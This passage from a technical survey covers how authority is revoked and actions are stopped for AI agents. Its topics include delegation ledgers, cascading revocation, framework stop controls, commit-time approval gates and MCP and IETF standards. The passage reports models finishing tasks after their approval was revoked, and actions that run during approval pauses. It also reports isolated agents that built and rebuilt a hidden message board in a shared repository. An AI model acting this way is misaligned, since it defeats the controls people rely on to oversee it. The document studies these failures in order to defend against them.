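The owner can choose among these schemes only if the office has the right records. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, examine what those records must contain. In their example, an agent schedules a data export that it is allowed to make. Before the export runs, the organization revokes the grant of the agent's manager. Two different histories could have led to this point:

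```
History 1   organization -> manager -> agent

History 2   organization -> manager -> agent
            organization -> agent
```

In both histories, the manager and the agent currently have permission, and a complete table of who can reach whom through delegation is the same. After the same revocation, the system must block the export in the first history and allow it in the second, so it cannot decide which to do from even a perfect list of current permissions.

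Choi and colleagues define a *residual authorization state* to capture everything that matters for later decisions. Two histories have the same state only if every possible sequence of future grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of different states that current permissions can hide. With N agents and one right, at least

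2^(N(N − 1)/2)

states can share exactly the same table of who can reach whom.

In the proof, the organization and N agents form a line, with the organization first, and each member grants the right to the next. Each member can therefore reach everyone further along. A shortcut is an optional direct grant that skips at least one place in the line. It never changes who can reach whom, because the line already connects its two ends. Of the N(N + 1)/2 forward pairs, the line uses N, which leaves N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, each of which may be present or absent.

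Any two of these histories differ in at least one shortcut. If someone revokes every other grant to the agent at the end of that shortcut, the agent can still act only in the history that contains the shortcut. A system that treated the two histories as the same would therefore give a wrong answer in one of them.

With ten agents and an organization, there are 55 − 10 = 45 possible shortcuts and 2^45 states, or about 35 trillion. The system needs 45 bits to tell them apart, even if it already knows who can reach whom. Choi and colleagues also calculate the total memory needed under different rules. For ten agents and one right, their formulas give:

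| Rule | Memory needed | Growth with N agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can revoke a grant | about 10 bits | N |
| Revocation, with one grantor per agent | about 32 bits | N log N |
| Revocation, with any number of grantors | about 100 bits | N² |

If permissions can be revoked, the system must store a yes or no for every possible direct grant, rather than just one for each agent. Each of the ten agents has ten possible grantors, so that makes 100 values instead of ten. Limiting each agent to one grantor saves memory but rules out the second history above, in which the extra grant kept the export running.

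Even the largest requirement is small for a database. A thousand agents would need about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, for each right. The result is more of a problem for designs in which a language model tracks permissions through a summary of past events.

Choi and colleagues prove a limit for such summaries too. Suppose m shortcuts are each equally likely to be present or absent, and the summary retains at most b bits of information about them. If someone then asks about one shortcut at random, the chance of a wrong answer is at least p, where p is no more than one half and

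−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 1 − b/m

A summary that retained half the information would lead to errors at least 11% of the time. Longer reasoning cannot reduce this minimum, but consulting the full record again can.

Their experiments use pairs of histories with the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but opposite correct answers. A model passes a pair only if it gets both answers right, so a model that always refuses passes none. Four open-weight models received extracts of up to 256 tokens from the event history. Three passed none of the 16 pairs, and the fourth passed two. When the models also received a trusted decision to allow or deny the request, each passed 15 or 16. When a dummy message in the same format replaced the decision, none of the models passed any pairs.

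The trusted decision contained the answer, so this test shows only that the models used it. The failures with extracts are also weak evidence about reasoning. In a separate test, the two histories in each pair had identical extracts, so no model could tell them apart from the extracts alone. GPT-5.6 passed none of the 32 pairs with those extracts and 30 with the full histories.

Another experiment is more relevant to agents that maintain their own memory. In it, two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, updated a record of the grants after every eight events. The space allowed was always enough for an exact ledger.

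| Information available | Qwen, of 96 pairs | Gemma, of 96 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own record | 57 | 61 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| Exact ledger | 94 | 88 |

Some of Gemma's records kept a grant but omitted the earlier grant it depended on. In tasks about expiry, its records contained enough information to pass the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The study used synthetic histories and tested few models, so stronger models may do better at this bookkeeping.

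Permissions shouldn't depend on that improvement, because ordinary software can do the job exactly. A ledger outside the model should list every direct grant still in force, with its giver, its recipient and the grant it relied on, and a program should check the ledger before each action. Choi and colleagues tested such a check with Qwen, which proposed eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect in the set where the check was only advisory, and none did in the set where it could block them. A provider's list of connected apps cannot replace this ledger, because it omits grants between agents.

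### Finding exactly who loses authority

With a complete ledger, a program can calculate the effect of a revocation. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent the grants as a graph G. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a series of valid grants connects to a trusted starting point, such as the owner. If someone revokes the grant e, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

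These are the agents for which every route from the owner passed through e. Unlike Griffiths and Wade, Liu and colleagues ignore the order of the grants. In the example with times, the chart agent would keep its access because a route still runs from the partner through the reporting agent. This seems better for a routine staff change, since the reporting agent could immediately restore the chart agent's access anyway.

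A departure often ends several grants at once, and the program has to consider them together. Suppose the owner withdraws both the manager's and the partner's grants to the reporting agent. Either withdrawal alone would cut off no agents, because the other grant would remain, but the two together cut off both agents. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, calculating the effect of each withdrawal separately and adding up the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of such cases.

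VERA is meant for agents that belong to different organizations and have no central server. The organization behind each grant signs it. The organization that runs the recipient signs a list of all the grants the recipient has accepted, so nobody can make an agent appear to have lost its permissions by leaving out a grant that is still in force. A service can check a revocation from these signed records. The check took just under half a second for 2,000 agents, nearly all of it spent verifying signatures. VERA relies on other systems to deliver revocations.

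Liu and colleagues compared VERA with two simpler methods by replaying 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with the LangGraph agent framework. The first method revokes everything below the withdrawn grant and gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. It cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another grantor still supported it. The second method follows the chain only within one organization and gave the right result in 49% of cases. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organization.

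VERA was right every time, but the researchers defined the right result using VERA's own rule. They also designed the workflows, so the percentages do not show how often real systems would make these mistakes. Their survey of 28 outside applications gives some evidence that shared agents are common. In the 18 workflow graphs they could test, revoking everything below a connection would have revoked too much for 54.9% of connections. But those connections show which component can follow which, and may not match actual grants of permission.

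The rule also assumes that any one surviving route is enough. If a payment needs approval from both the manager and the partner, losing either should end the permission, and VERA would need a different formula. A surviving route may also have been granted for a different purpose. The partner might have authorized the reporting agent only for budget forecasts, while the manager wanted monthly client reports. Zhu and Wang require running work to switch explicitly to a surviving source of authority before it continues, and the system could then check whether the partner's grant covers client reports. Queued jobs on workers shared by several tasks need additional handling.

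### Revoking too much or too little

Liu and colleagues count two kinds of error. *Over-revocation* is the number of agents that lose authority they should have kept, which interrupts legitimate work. *Under-revocation* is the number that keep authority they should have lost, which leaves a security hole.

Simple counts can mislead, because leaving one payment agent with access may do more harm than cutting off twenty chart agents. An office could weight each agent by the damage it could do, as in the blast-radius calculation. Revoking too many permissions can also weaken security, because if reports break every time someone leaves, staff will be tempted to give agents broad permissions under a shared account that stays active.

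The reason for the revocation should determine which error to risk. After an ordinary resignation, the exact calculation is suitable. If someone has hijacked the reporting agent, a correct calculation can still leave the attacker with access, because withdrawing the manager's grant would leave the agent with the one from the partner. The office should revoke everything the agent holds, which Liu and colleagues also consider appropriate after someone steals a key. If the office only suspects a hijacking, suspending the grants makes an overreaction easier to correct.

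### Restricting agents before revocation

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose automatic restrictions for this uncertain period. Suppose a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. A monitor reports that A may be compromised, but C's credentials are still valid and nobody has revoked anything. Khan and Syed separate the permissions that C received, D, from those it may use at the moment, E(t). The second set can shrink and recover, but it can never exceed the first:

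E(t) ⊆ D

If C received permission to read and write, the policy might let it continue reading but block writing until someone has investigated A. Checks outside the model allow an operation only if it is within D, the current restrictions on that branch of the work allow it, and the policy allows it given the condition of C and the relevant agents above it. A branch can be in normal mode, restricted mode, or a "jail" mode that excludes sensitive operations. Jail mode limits only what the agent may do through the checking program. Isolating the agent's process or network connection requires a separate sandbox.

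Warnings can also affect agents further up the chain. If C reads a malicious document, the system can review any actions by A and B that depend on C's work. A's and B's unrelated tasks continue because the restriction applies only to one branch. An ordinary cascade would not reach A or B, since it follows grants only downwards. In the accountant's office, a warning about the chart agent could hold back the report that includes its charts while the reporting agent continued with a different client's work.

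Khan and Syed present a design but no measurements. The design relies on an outside monitor to detect compromise, on trustworthy records of the delegation chain, and on every protected action passing through the check. By default, the system refuses a request when required information about an agent is missing or out of date. A failed monitor could therefore stop every agent that depends on it, as an unreachable authorization server could. False alarms would cause similar interruptions on a smaller scale, and an attacker who could trigger them might do so to disrupt work.

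## Stopping work already under way

Revoking an agent's permission only affects requests that some program has yet to check. Suppose the accountant's assistant also pays the invoices, and the accountant cancels the job halfway through. The office's checking program refuses the assistant's next request, but other programs may have accepted earlier ones:

| Left behind | Why revoking the token may not stop it | Who can stop it |
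| --- | --- | --- |
| an email in a queue | the mail server checked the token when it accepted the message | the mail server, until it hands the message on |
| a payment scheduled for Monday | the scheduler runs the job with its own credential | whoever controls the scheduler |
| money reserved at the bank | the bank completes the payment without checking the token again | the bank |
| a token made for a sub-agent | the issuer treats it as independent of the first token | the issuer, through a separate revocation |

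In their paper on revocation for long-running agents, Zhu and Wang point out that a cancelled task can still have effects through a queue, a timer or a reservation, even after the program that started it has exited.

The *commit point* is the last moment when a system can still stop an action from taking effect. An email reaches it when the server hands the message over for delivery, and a payment reaches it when the bank captures the money. A service that checks permission only when it accepts a request will miss any revocation made between then and the commit point.

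### What a cancellation request does

Cancellation is optional in the Model Context Protocol. A client asks for it by sending the server a notification that identifies the request. Under the July 28 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a program whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting for a response. Over a web connection, the program cancels the request by closing the response stream.

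Cancelling a request doesn't necessarily stop the tool. The Model Context Protocol developers explain in the documentation for the Ruby version of their software that cancellation "does not forcibly terminate tool code", so a long-running tool has to check whether someone has cancelled the request. If the tool finishes anyway, the server withholds the response. A client that cancels an email slightly too late may therefore never receive confirmation that the email was sent.

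Cancellation is also limited in A2A, a protocol through which one agent can hand a task to another. Zhu and Wang describe it as "an attempt to cancel rather than a guarantee" that the work has stopped. They consider this reasonable, because no protocol can promise to stop remote work that has passed its commit point. A reply to a cancellation request therefore doesn't prove that nothing more will happen.

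Similarly, halting output stops the model from choosing further actions, but a payment that a bank has already accepted still goes through.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model's tool calls and offers controls such as approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls stop the agent's actions. Someone using them would expect that no action needing approval happens during the pause, a rejected action never happens, resuming the work doesn't repeat an action, and nothing happens after the framework reports a cancellation or timeout.

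Khan tested this without a language model. Each test was a tiny workflow made of ordinary functions, with a log entry at the point where a real tool would send an email or take a payment. The log showed whether the action came before or after the stop. None of the six frameworks met all the expectations:

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
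| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes, on a worker thread | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread | no |
| CrewAI | no pause before actions | not tested | yes | yes, before the error appears |

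The approval result is the most serious. Suppose a workflow asks a person to approve a refund and, in a parallel branch, emails the customer that the money is on its way. The pause stops only the refund branch, so the email goes out while the person is still deciding, and rejecting the refund can't unsend it. All five frameworks that can pause before an action behaved this way. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no such pause to test.

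A faster decision would not help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver the decision. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. During the pauses, LangGraph ran all 577 actions it had scheduled in the same step as the pause, but none of the 694 in later steps.

LangGraph can repeat actions when it resumes work because, as its documentation describes, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning. If the step took a payment before asking for approval, it takes the payment twice. The other three frameworks tested for repeated actions keep a record of completed work.

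Whether cancellation works depends on how a tool runs. Python can interrupt some functions while they wait for a reply, but not one that is busy on a separate worker thread. In JavaScript, even a function that was only waiting completed its action after cancellation.

The timeout results show that better designs are possible. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow its timeout to be set on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns about the limitation before the tool runs. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline and reports the timeout only after the action has happened.

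Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used system built for long-running workflows, which saves the result of each completed action. Temporal did not repeat the completed action when the workflow resumed, but a parallel action still went ahead while the workflow waited for approval. A cancelled tool stopped only if it had been reporting its progress to Temporal, as Temporal's documentation explains.

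### How often models trigger the problem

The tests without a model show that these failures can happen. To see whether real models would cause them, Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had often produced the problem in earlier trials. The models asked for a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn in 215 of 1,200 runs, and the consequential action happened during the approval pause every time:

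| Model | Runs with an action during the pause, of 300 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The workflow in this experiment put the pause on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one, so the action was almost certain to go ahead once the model had made the requests for both branches together. The 215 runs mainly measure how often models make both requests together on tasks chosen to encourage it.

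It was much rarer on tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools. The models often looked up several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. They asked for a change that would need approval in 71 turns, none of which included a lookup. GPT-4o asked for two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

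However, this caution depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't unusual, since 60 of 165 tasks require at least two changes in τ-bench's own solutions. A developer who relies on a model to request actions one at a time could find that it requests several at once on a new kind of task, or that a different model does.

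Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, including work that restarted from the beginning and work that ran to completion after being cancelled. None describes an action that ran while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. People may not notice when that happens, but the evidence for it so far comes from experiments.

### A gate outside the framework

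Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a small separate program that must approve each tool's action, such as sending an email or taking a payment, before the tool can carry it out. The framework can still run its branches in parallel.

In the refund example, both tools submit their actions to the gate. The developer has marked both actions as needing approval, so the gate holds the refund and the email until a person decides on each. If the person rejects the refund, the gate refuses it and any later retry by the workflow. If someone cancels the whole run, the gate refuses anything the run submits afterward, including requests from a worker thread that is still running. Each action has a name, such as `refund:1042`, so the gate can recognize a repeated request and refuse it.

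In the same 1,200 runs, no consequential action got past the gate. SoundGate also prevented the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks. To check that it did not block legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

These results assume that every consequential action goes through the gate, the condition that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. A tool that a developer forgets to connect to the gate can act unchecked. On Linux, an administrator can limit a tool's process so that the gate is the only network address it can reach. The forgotten tool then fails with an error. Files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

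The gate also relies on stable names. If a framework renames a payment on each retry, the gate will treat every attempt as a new payment. It can't check whether an approver has made a good decision, or recall an action it has released. If the gate stops working, tools have to stop acting. Khan considers this the right tradeoff for irreversible actions, but an office would need to plan for the interruption.

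### Approvals that change before the action

A person might approve a payment at noon and withdraw the approval at 12:05, before the agent makes the payment. If the agent checked the approval only at noon, the payment still goes through. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* failure, because the facts change between the check and the action that relies on it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the sink check authority at the commit point, in the same indivisible step as the action. The paper calls this *commit-time authorization*. It defines five kinds of evidence, illustrated here with an agent that wants to change the status of support ticket 42:

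| Evidence | Question at the commit point | For the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Is there an approval in force for this exact action? | approval 3 covers the status change |
| Premise | Do the facts behind the approval still hold? | the ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Has everything that had to come first finished? | the approval process is complete |
| Binding | Does the request match the approved action? | it changes ticket 42, not ticket 99 |
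| Eligibility | May this part of the work still act? | nobody has cancelled it |

The grant and the binding are compulsory. The owner of the service decides which of the other three an action needs.

Checking each item separately isn't enough. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. A customer then adds a comment, which creates version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it, and forgets about approval 3:

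| | In force? | Given for the current version? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval 3 | yes | no, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | no, revoked | yes, for version 8 |

A careless program looks for an approval that is in force and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence that an approval matches the current version and finds approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, so the program changes the ticket, although no approval in force covers version 8. The error lies in the order of the conditions:

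```
careless check:  for every condition, some approval meets it
correct check:   some approval meets every condition
```

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, prevents the mix-up by requiring each piece of evidence to be labelled with the approval it belongs to. The evidence comes from the services responsible for it, not from the agent. CommitGate checks for one complete set of evidence, and the sink checks again as it makes the change. If the manager gives a new approval for version 8, the change can go ahead even though approval 3 is still out of date.

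The final check is harder when one service stores approvals and another stores tickets, because neither can lock the other's records. The approval service then issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change that expires after a short time. The ticket service uses it up as it makes the change. A manager who revokes the approval after the reservation exists may be too late. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within ε seconds, the change can still happen up to

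τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. The exposure window is short, but it doesn't disappear.

### Evidence from products and models

To show that deployed products have had such problems, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the AI agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors had already fixed all the reported flaws. In 12 of the advisories, the approval never covered what the agent did. For example, a user approved a command as displayed, but the display left out some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

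Santos-Grueiro then tested whether models notice when their authority changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, an approval or another necessary condition changed. Depending on the version of the test, the agent received no notice, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task without authority:

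| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filter refused some of the requests. The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it with its ordinary tools, but GPT still completed 8 without authority and Sonnet completed 9.

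Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it had requested the preparation and the final change together, before any notice could arrive. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT checked after the approval changed in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet checked in 12 and Qwen never did. A service that detects that an approval is gone should therefore tell the agent, and the sink should still check the approval in case the notice comes too late.

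Santos-Grueiro tested what agents do after a refusal by having GPT, Fable and Sonnet fix bugs in a program and try to publish the result to production. In 12 runs, he revoked the production approval without telling the agents. A release service that checked only whether the code or its destination had changed published all 12 results, and the code passed its tests. With CommitGate, none of 12 matching runs published to production. In 11 of them, the agent instead published to a staging site, which had its own approval and which the instructions named as the alternative. In the other, the agent stopped. CommitGate also allowed all 12 production releases whose approval was still in force.

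CommitGate's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than a simpler authorization program, and added less than a millisecond to a complete process of about 50 milliseconds. Its refusals are a bigger drawback than the delay. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version of the record and invalidated the other 15 permissions. Some refusals followed changes to a field that the agent had never read. An office could avoid many of these refusals by tying an approval to the facts that matter, such as a payment's amount and recipient, instead of to the version of the whole record.

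### Ending one user's authority

A single check at the commit point can't show that a cancelled job has ended everywhere. Suppose a worker agent makes payments for both the accountant and the partner, and the accountant's job has left a message in a queue and reserved money at the bank. The office revokes the accountant's token, receives a successful reply to its cancellation request and sees the original program exit, but the worker can still pick up the message and complete the payment. Shutting down the worker would prevent that payment but also interrupt the partner's payments.

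Zhu and Wang propose a method for ending only the accountant's authority, which they call *root-scoped quiescence*. The "root" is the original source of the authority, here the accountant's grant. The office has to complete four steps:

1. The issuer retires the grant, so nobody can create new permissions from it. At the same moment, it fixes a list of the messages that the accountant's work has already sent between services.
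2. Each sink installs a block against actions that rely on the retired grant. If the bank accepted a payment before its block took effect, it must issue a receipt that shows the order of events.
3. The office accounts for every message on the list. A service may have accepted it, a block may have refused it, or it may have expired.
4. Shared work can continue under the partner's authority if that authority is sufficient without the accountant's. The system must record the switch and can't widen the work in the process.

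The list of messages prevents two reports, each true when made, from together wrongly suggesting that the work has ended. Suppose the queue service reports that it has nothing waiting for the bank, then sends the bank a message a moment later. The bank reports that it has no work from the accountant before that message arrives.

The method gives one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means that no registered sink can accept another action under the retired grant. *Not quiescent* means that the office has found something still active, such as an unprocessed message. *Indeterminate* means that the evidence is missing or contradictory. A long silence is not enough to change either of the last two verdicts to *quiescent*.

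Zhu and Wang tested their implementation in 17 cases on a local system. The most useful cases compare what happened to an action that the worker had already scheduled:

| Intervention | Cases | Scheduled action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation only | 2 | accepted |
| Grant retired, but no block at the sink | 1 | accepted |
| Grant retired and sink blocked | 2 | refused |
| The same, after a restart or with an out-of-date process | 2 | refused |

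All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed the results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to look valid. The comparison shows that the results depended on the block at the sink. But the tests used no outside services, so they don't show that a real bank or mail provider could supply the necessary evidence.

Many services may be unable to confirm that work already under way has stopped. If a bank offers no way to look up a payment reservation, block it or confirm that it has expired, an office can't tell from outside whether a payment is still pending. It then has to leave the verdict indeterminate, perhaps permanently. An office should check that a service has these controls before letting an agent use it, because it can't add them during an emergency.

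### Stopping only the work that bad data reached

Zhu and Wang's method starts with a grant that someone wants to end, but after a fault the office may know only that one agent has produced bad output. Other agents may already have read that output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which agents read which data. When an alert identifies a faulty item, Airlock uses this record to find and stop the work that depended on that item.

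They tested Airlock on a smart-home service. A planning agent wrote a device schedule with an error in it, and an assistant read the schedule before answering users and switching a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled other devices without using the schedule. The early alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, and the late one 15 seconds after it began serving users. The table gives averages per run, with the early alert first:

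| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Correct answers | Unrelated device commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Reject the schedule | 0 / 13 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

When the alert came early, before the assistant had read the faulty schedule, rejecting the schedule worked best. Once the assistant had read it, rejecting it was useless because the error was already in the assistant's memory. Airlock then stopped every faulty lamp command without interfering with the automation agent, but stopping the faulty agent's team achieved the same result. Airlock's second mode removes only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant can keep answering users, but nearly all its answers still rely on the faulty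 schedule.

Airlock's advantage was clearer in wider tests. Zhan and colleagues report that it preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that let no faulty actions through, without redoing any of it. Airlock needs an accurate alert, a record of everything the agents exchange, and enough time to act. In the smart-home test, the first preventable faulty command typically came 7.6 seconds after the late alert, and the slowest 1% of control messages to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or more. Airlock therefore checks each device command again at the commit point. Stop orders and device commands use the same lock, so a command can't go through while a stop order is taking effect.

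In Zhan and colleagues' workflow tests, emptying the queues after a late alert would have prevented very little, because agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions by then. The other 75 would have come from agents that had not yet started the relevant work.

Halting every running agent can also fail to stop an activity if new agents start later. Zhan and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared software repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 1,200 of them used it.

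### Effects that cannot be undone

After the commit point, the office can only try to repair the damage. If the assistant has paid a false invoice, the accountant can ask for the money back, but that request is a new action and needs its own permission. Zhu and Wang also treat repairs as separate work. The office should give someone other than the assistant the right to request a refund. Otherwise, revoking the assistant's access could also remove the means of correcting its mistakes. An email to the wrong person has no equivalent remedy, because the recipient may already have read it.

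Some actions have more than one commit point. For example, a shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. Khan suggests requiring approval at the step that nobody can reverse, which here is usually the collection. If someone rejects the collection, the reservation remains until it expires or the shop cancels it.

A service can also move the commit point later, as Railway did when it began delaying deletions after the PocketOS incident. The accountant's office could hold the assistant's summary for ten minutes before sending it. The manager would lose very little by waiting, and the accountant would have time to notice a wrong figure or cancel the job. The mail server would have to check the grant again before sending, or the summary would go out even if the accountant had revoked the grant during the delay.

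## Testing whether the controls hold

Someone deciding whether to accept an agent system will probably start with the vendor's list of supported standards. They need to read it carefully, because several of the documents about AI agents are still drafts, and even the published standards make important controls optional. They also have to test the running system for any controls the list doesn't establish.

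### What MCP requires

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization* (2026), part of MCP's July 28 revision, sets rules for tool servers that agents reach over the web. Servers that communicate directly with a host on the same machine should instead take their credentials from that machine's settings. A vendor's claim to follow MCP's authorization rules may therefore not cover the product's local tools.

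Under the rules, a tool server must accept only tokens that the issuer made for that server. It must answer an expired or invalid token with error 401 and must never forward a client's token to another service. Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them. Neither page has a rule on revocation, and MCP's list of underlying standards omits the OAuth standards for revocation, introspection and token exchange. A server that checks only a token's signature, intended recipient and dates can follow these rules and still accept a revoked token until it expires. The authorization server may still support revocation, but the buyer has to ask separately.

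MCP also makes it easier to widen a permission than to narrow it. If a token lacks a required scope, the tool server should reply with error 403 and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with that scope plus every scope it requested before. The rules include no step for giving a scope back, so an assistant that needed to send one email in the morning may still be able to send email that evening.

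The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the first to include authorization, required a server that let users sign in through another company to check the status of that company's token before accepting its own. The current MCP pages no longer include this rule. Model Context Protocol (2025) reorganized the design in June 2025 so that tool servers accept tokens from an authorization server, and clients must name the server each token is for. A tester should withdraw the grant at the outside company and check whether the tool server still returns data it has stored.

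Two of the changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) call for new tests. First, servers no longer keep a session for each client. To keep state between calls, a server gives the client a handle, an ordinary value that the client includes in later calls. A handle created before a revocation shouldn't work with an invalid token or with another user's valid token. Second, if a connection breaks during a call, the client must repeat the request under a new ID, so a payment tool that detects repeats only by their ID could pay twice.

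### Finished standards and drafts

The IETF has published standards for token exchange, revocation and detailed authorization requests, but its work on agents is newer. Since June, the charter of its OAuth working group, *Web Authorization Protocol* (IETF, 2026), has included agents that act for users as something the group still has to develop. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) mentions a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the group. At a June meeting, George Fletcher said there was "too much for one person to read", according to *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (IETF, 2026). An internet draft is valid for at most six months and its authors can change it at any time, so a vendor that implements one should state which version it used.

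OAuth identity chaining covers requests that cross from one organization to another. The IETF's steering group had approved its specification as a future standard by August, and it is close to publication. The accountant's assistant would ask the office's authorization server for a short-lived signed grant addressed to a supplier's authorization server, which would check the grant and issue its own access token. The office can refuse to issue more grants, but the supplier's server controls any token it has already issued, so the office needs another way to tell that server about a revocation.

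DeCock describes an early draft that would change how people approve agents' actions. Today the agent's host often asks for confirmation, and the service can't verify what the person approved. Under the draft, a bank could respond to a request for a $5,000 transfer with a signed description of that transfer. The agent passes the description unchanged to the authorization server, which gets approval from the right person. The agent then tries again with a token for that transfer only.

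*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing standards into advice for agents. The draft says that every agent credential must have an expiry time and that the language model must never have access to credentials. It advises against fixed API keys and treats short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation, although a stolen one still works until it expires. An IETF working group adopted the draft and by September had replaced it with its own version.

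Individual drafts address other gaps. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes revocation that cascades in real time. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) specifies attenuated delegation through token exchange but leaves out budgets, audit storage and event delivery.

Alongside the Shared Signals Framework, the OpenID Foundation has published CAEP, which defines eight types of event message. DeCock notes that CAEP leaves many choices to developers, so two products that support it may not work together without changes. A stricter profile was due for a member vote by October 10, 2026.

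NIST has no requirements for agent authorization yet, so a vendor can't truthfully claim to comply with them. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues contains only questions about delegation and revocation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 responses to it, and NCCoE's project web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. NIST's September guidelines on tokens are separate and voluntary.

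### Eight tests in the accountant's office

The tester needs a copy of the office with a test mailbox, invented invoices, a test bank and a mail server that delivers nothing to real people. A script should stand in for the agent and attempt every forbidden action, because a real model might not attempt them, and the tester could mistake its restraint for working controls. Each request that should be refused also needs a matching request that should succeed, such as the same read shortly before the revocation. Otherwise, a broken mail service would pass most of the tests.

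| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expired token | reads an invoice on Friday at 5:59 pm and again at 6:01 | the first read succeeds and the second fails |
| Revoked ancestor | withdraws the assistant's grant while the sub-agent's token has hours left | the sub-agent loses access within the promised exposure window |
| Alternative support | withdraws the manager's grant to the reporting agent but leaves the partner's | the agent continues only the work that the partner's grant covers |
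| Revocation after approval | approves the summary, then withdraws the grant while the email is in the queue | the email never leaves |
| Wider scope | has the sub-agent request permission to send email | it gets no such permission, and can still read invoices |
| Pooled permissions | has the sub-agent read a marked sentence and the assistant try to send it to an outsider | the sentence stays in the office |
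| Unconfirmed stop | disconnects the test bank just after it accepts a payment, then revokes the grant | the system reports that it can't tell whether the payment will go through |
| Route around the check | tries to reach the mail service directly from the assistant's machine | the attempt fails |

The expiry test should include renewals. Using the refresh token at 6:01 pm should fail, and exchanging the access token at 5:59 pm should not produce a token that lasts beyond 6 pm. The revoked-ancestor test should also have the sub-agent try to exchange its token after the revocation.

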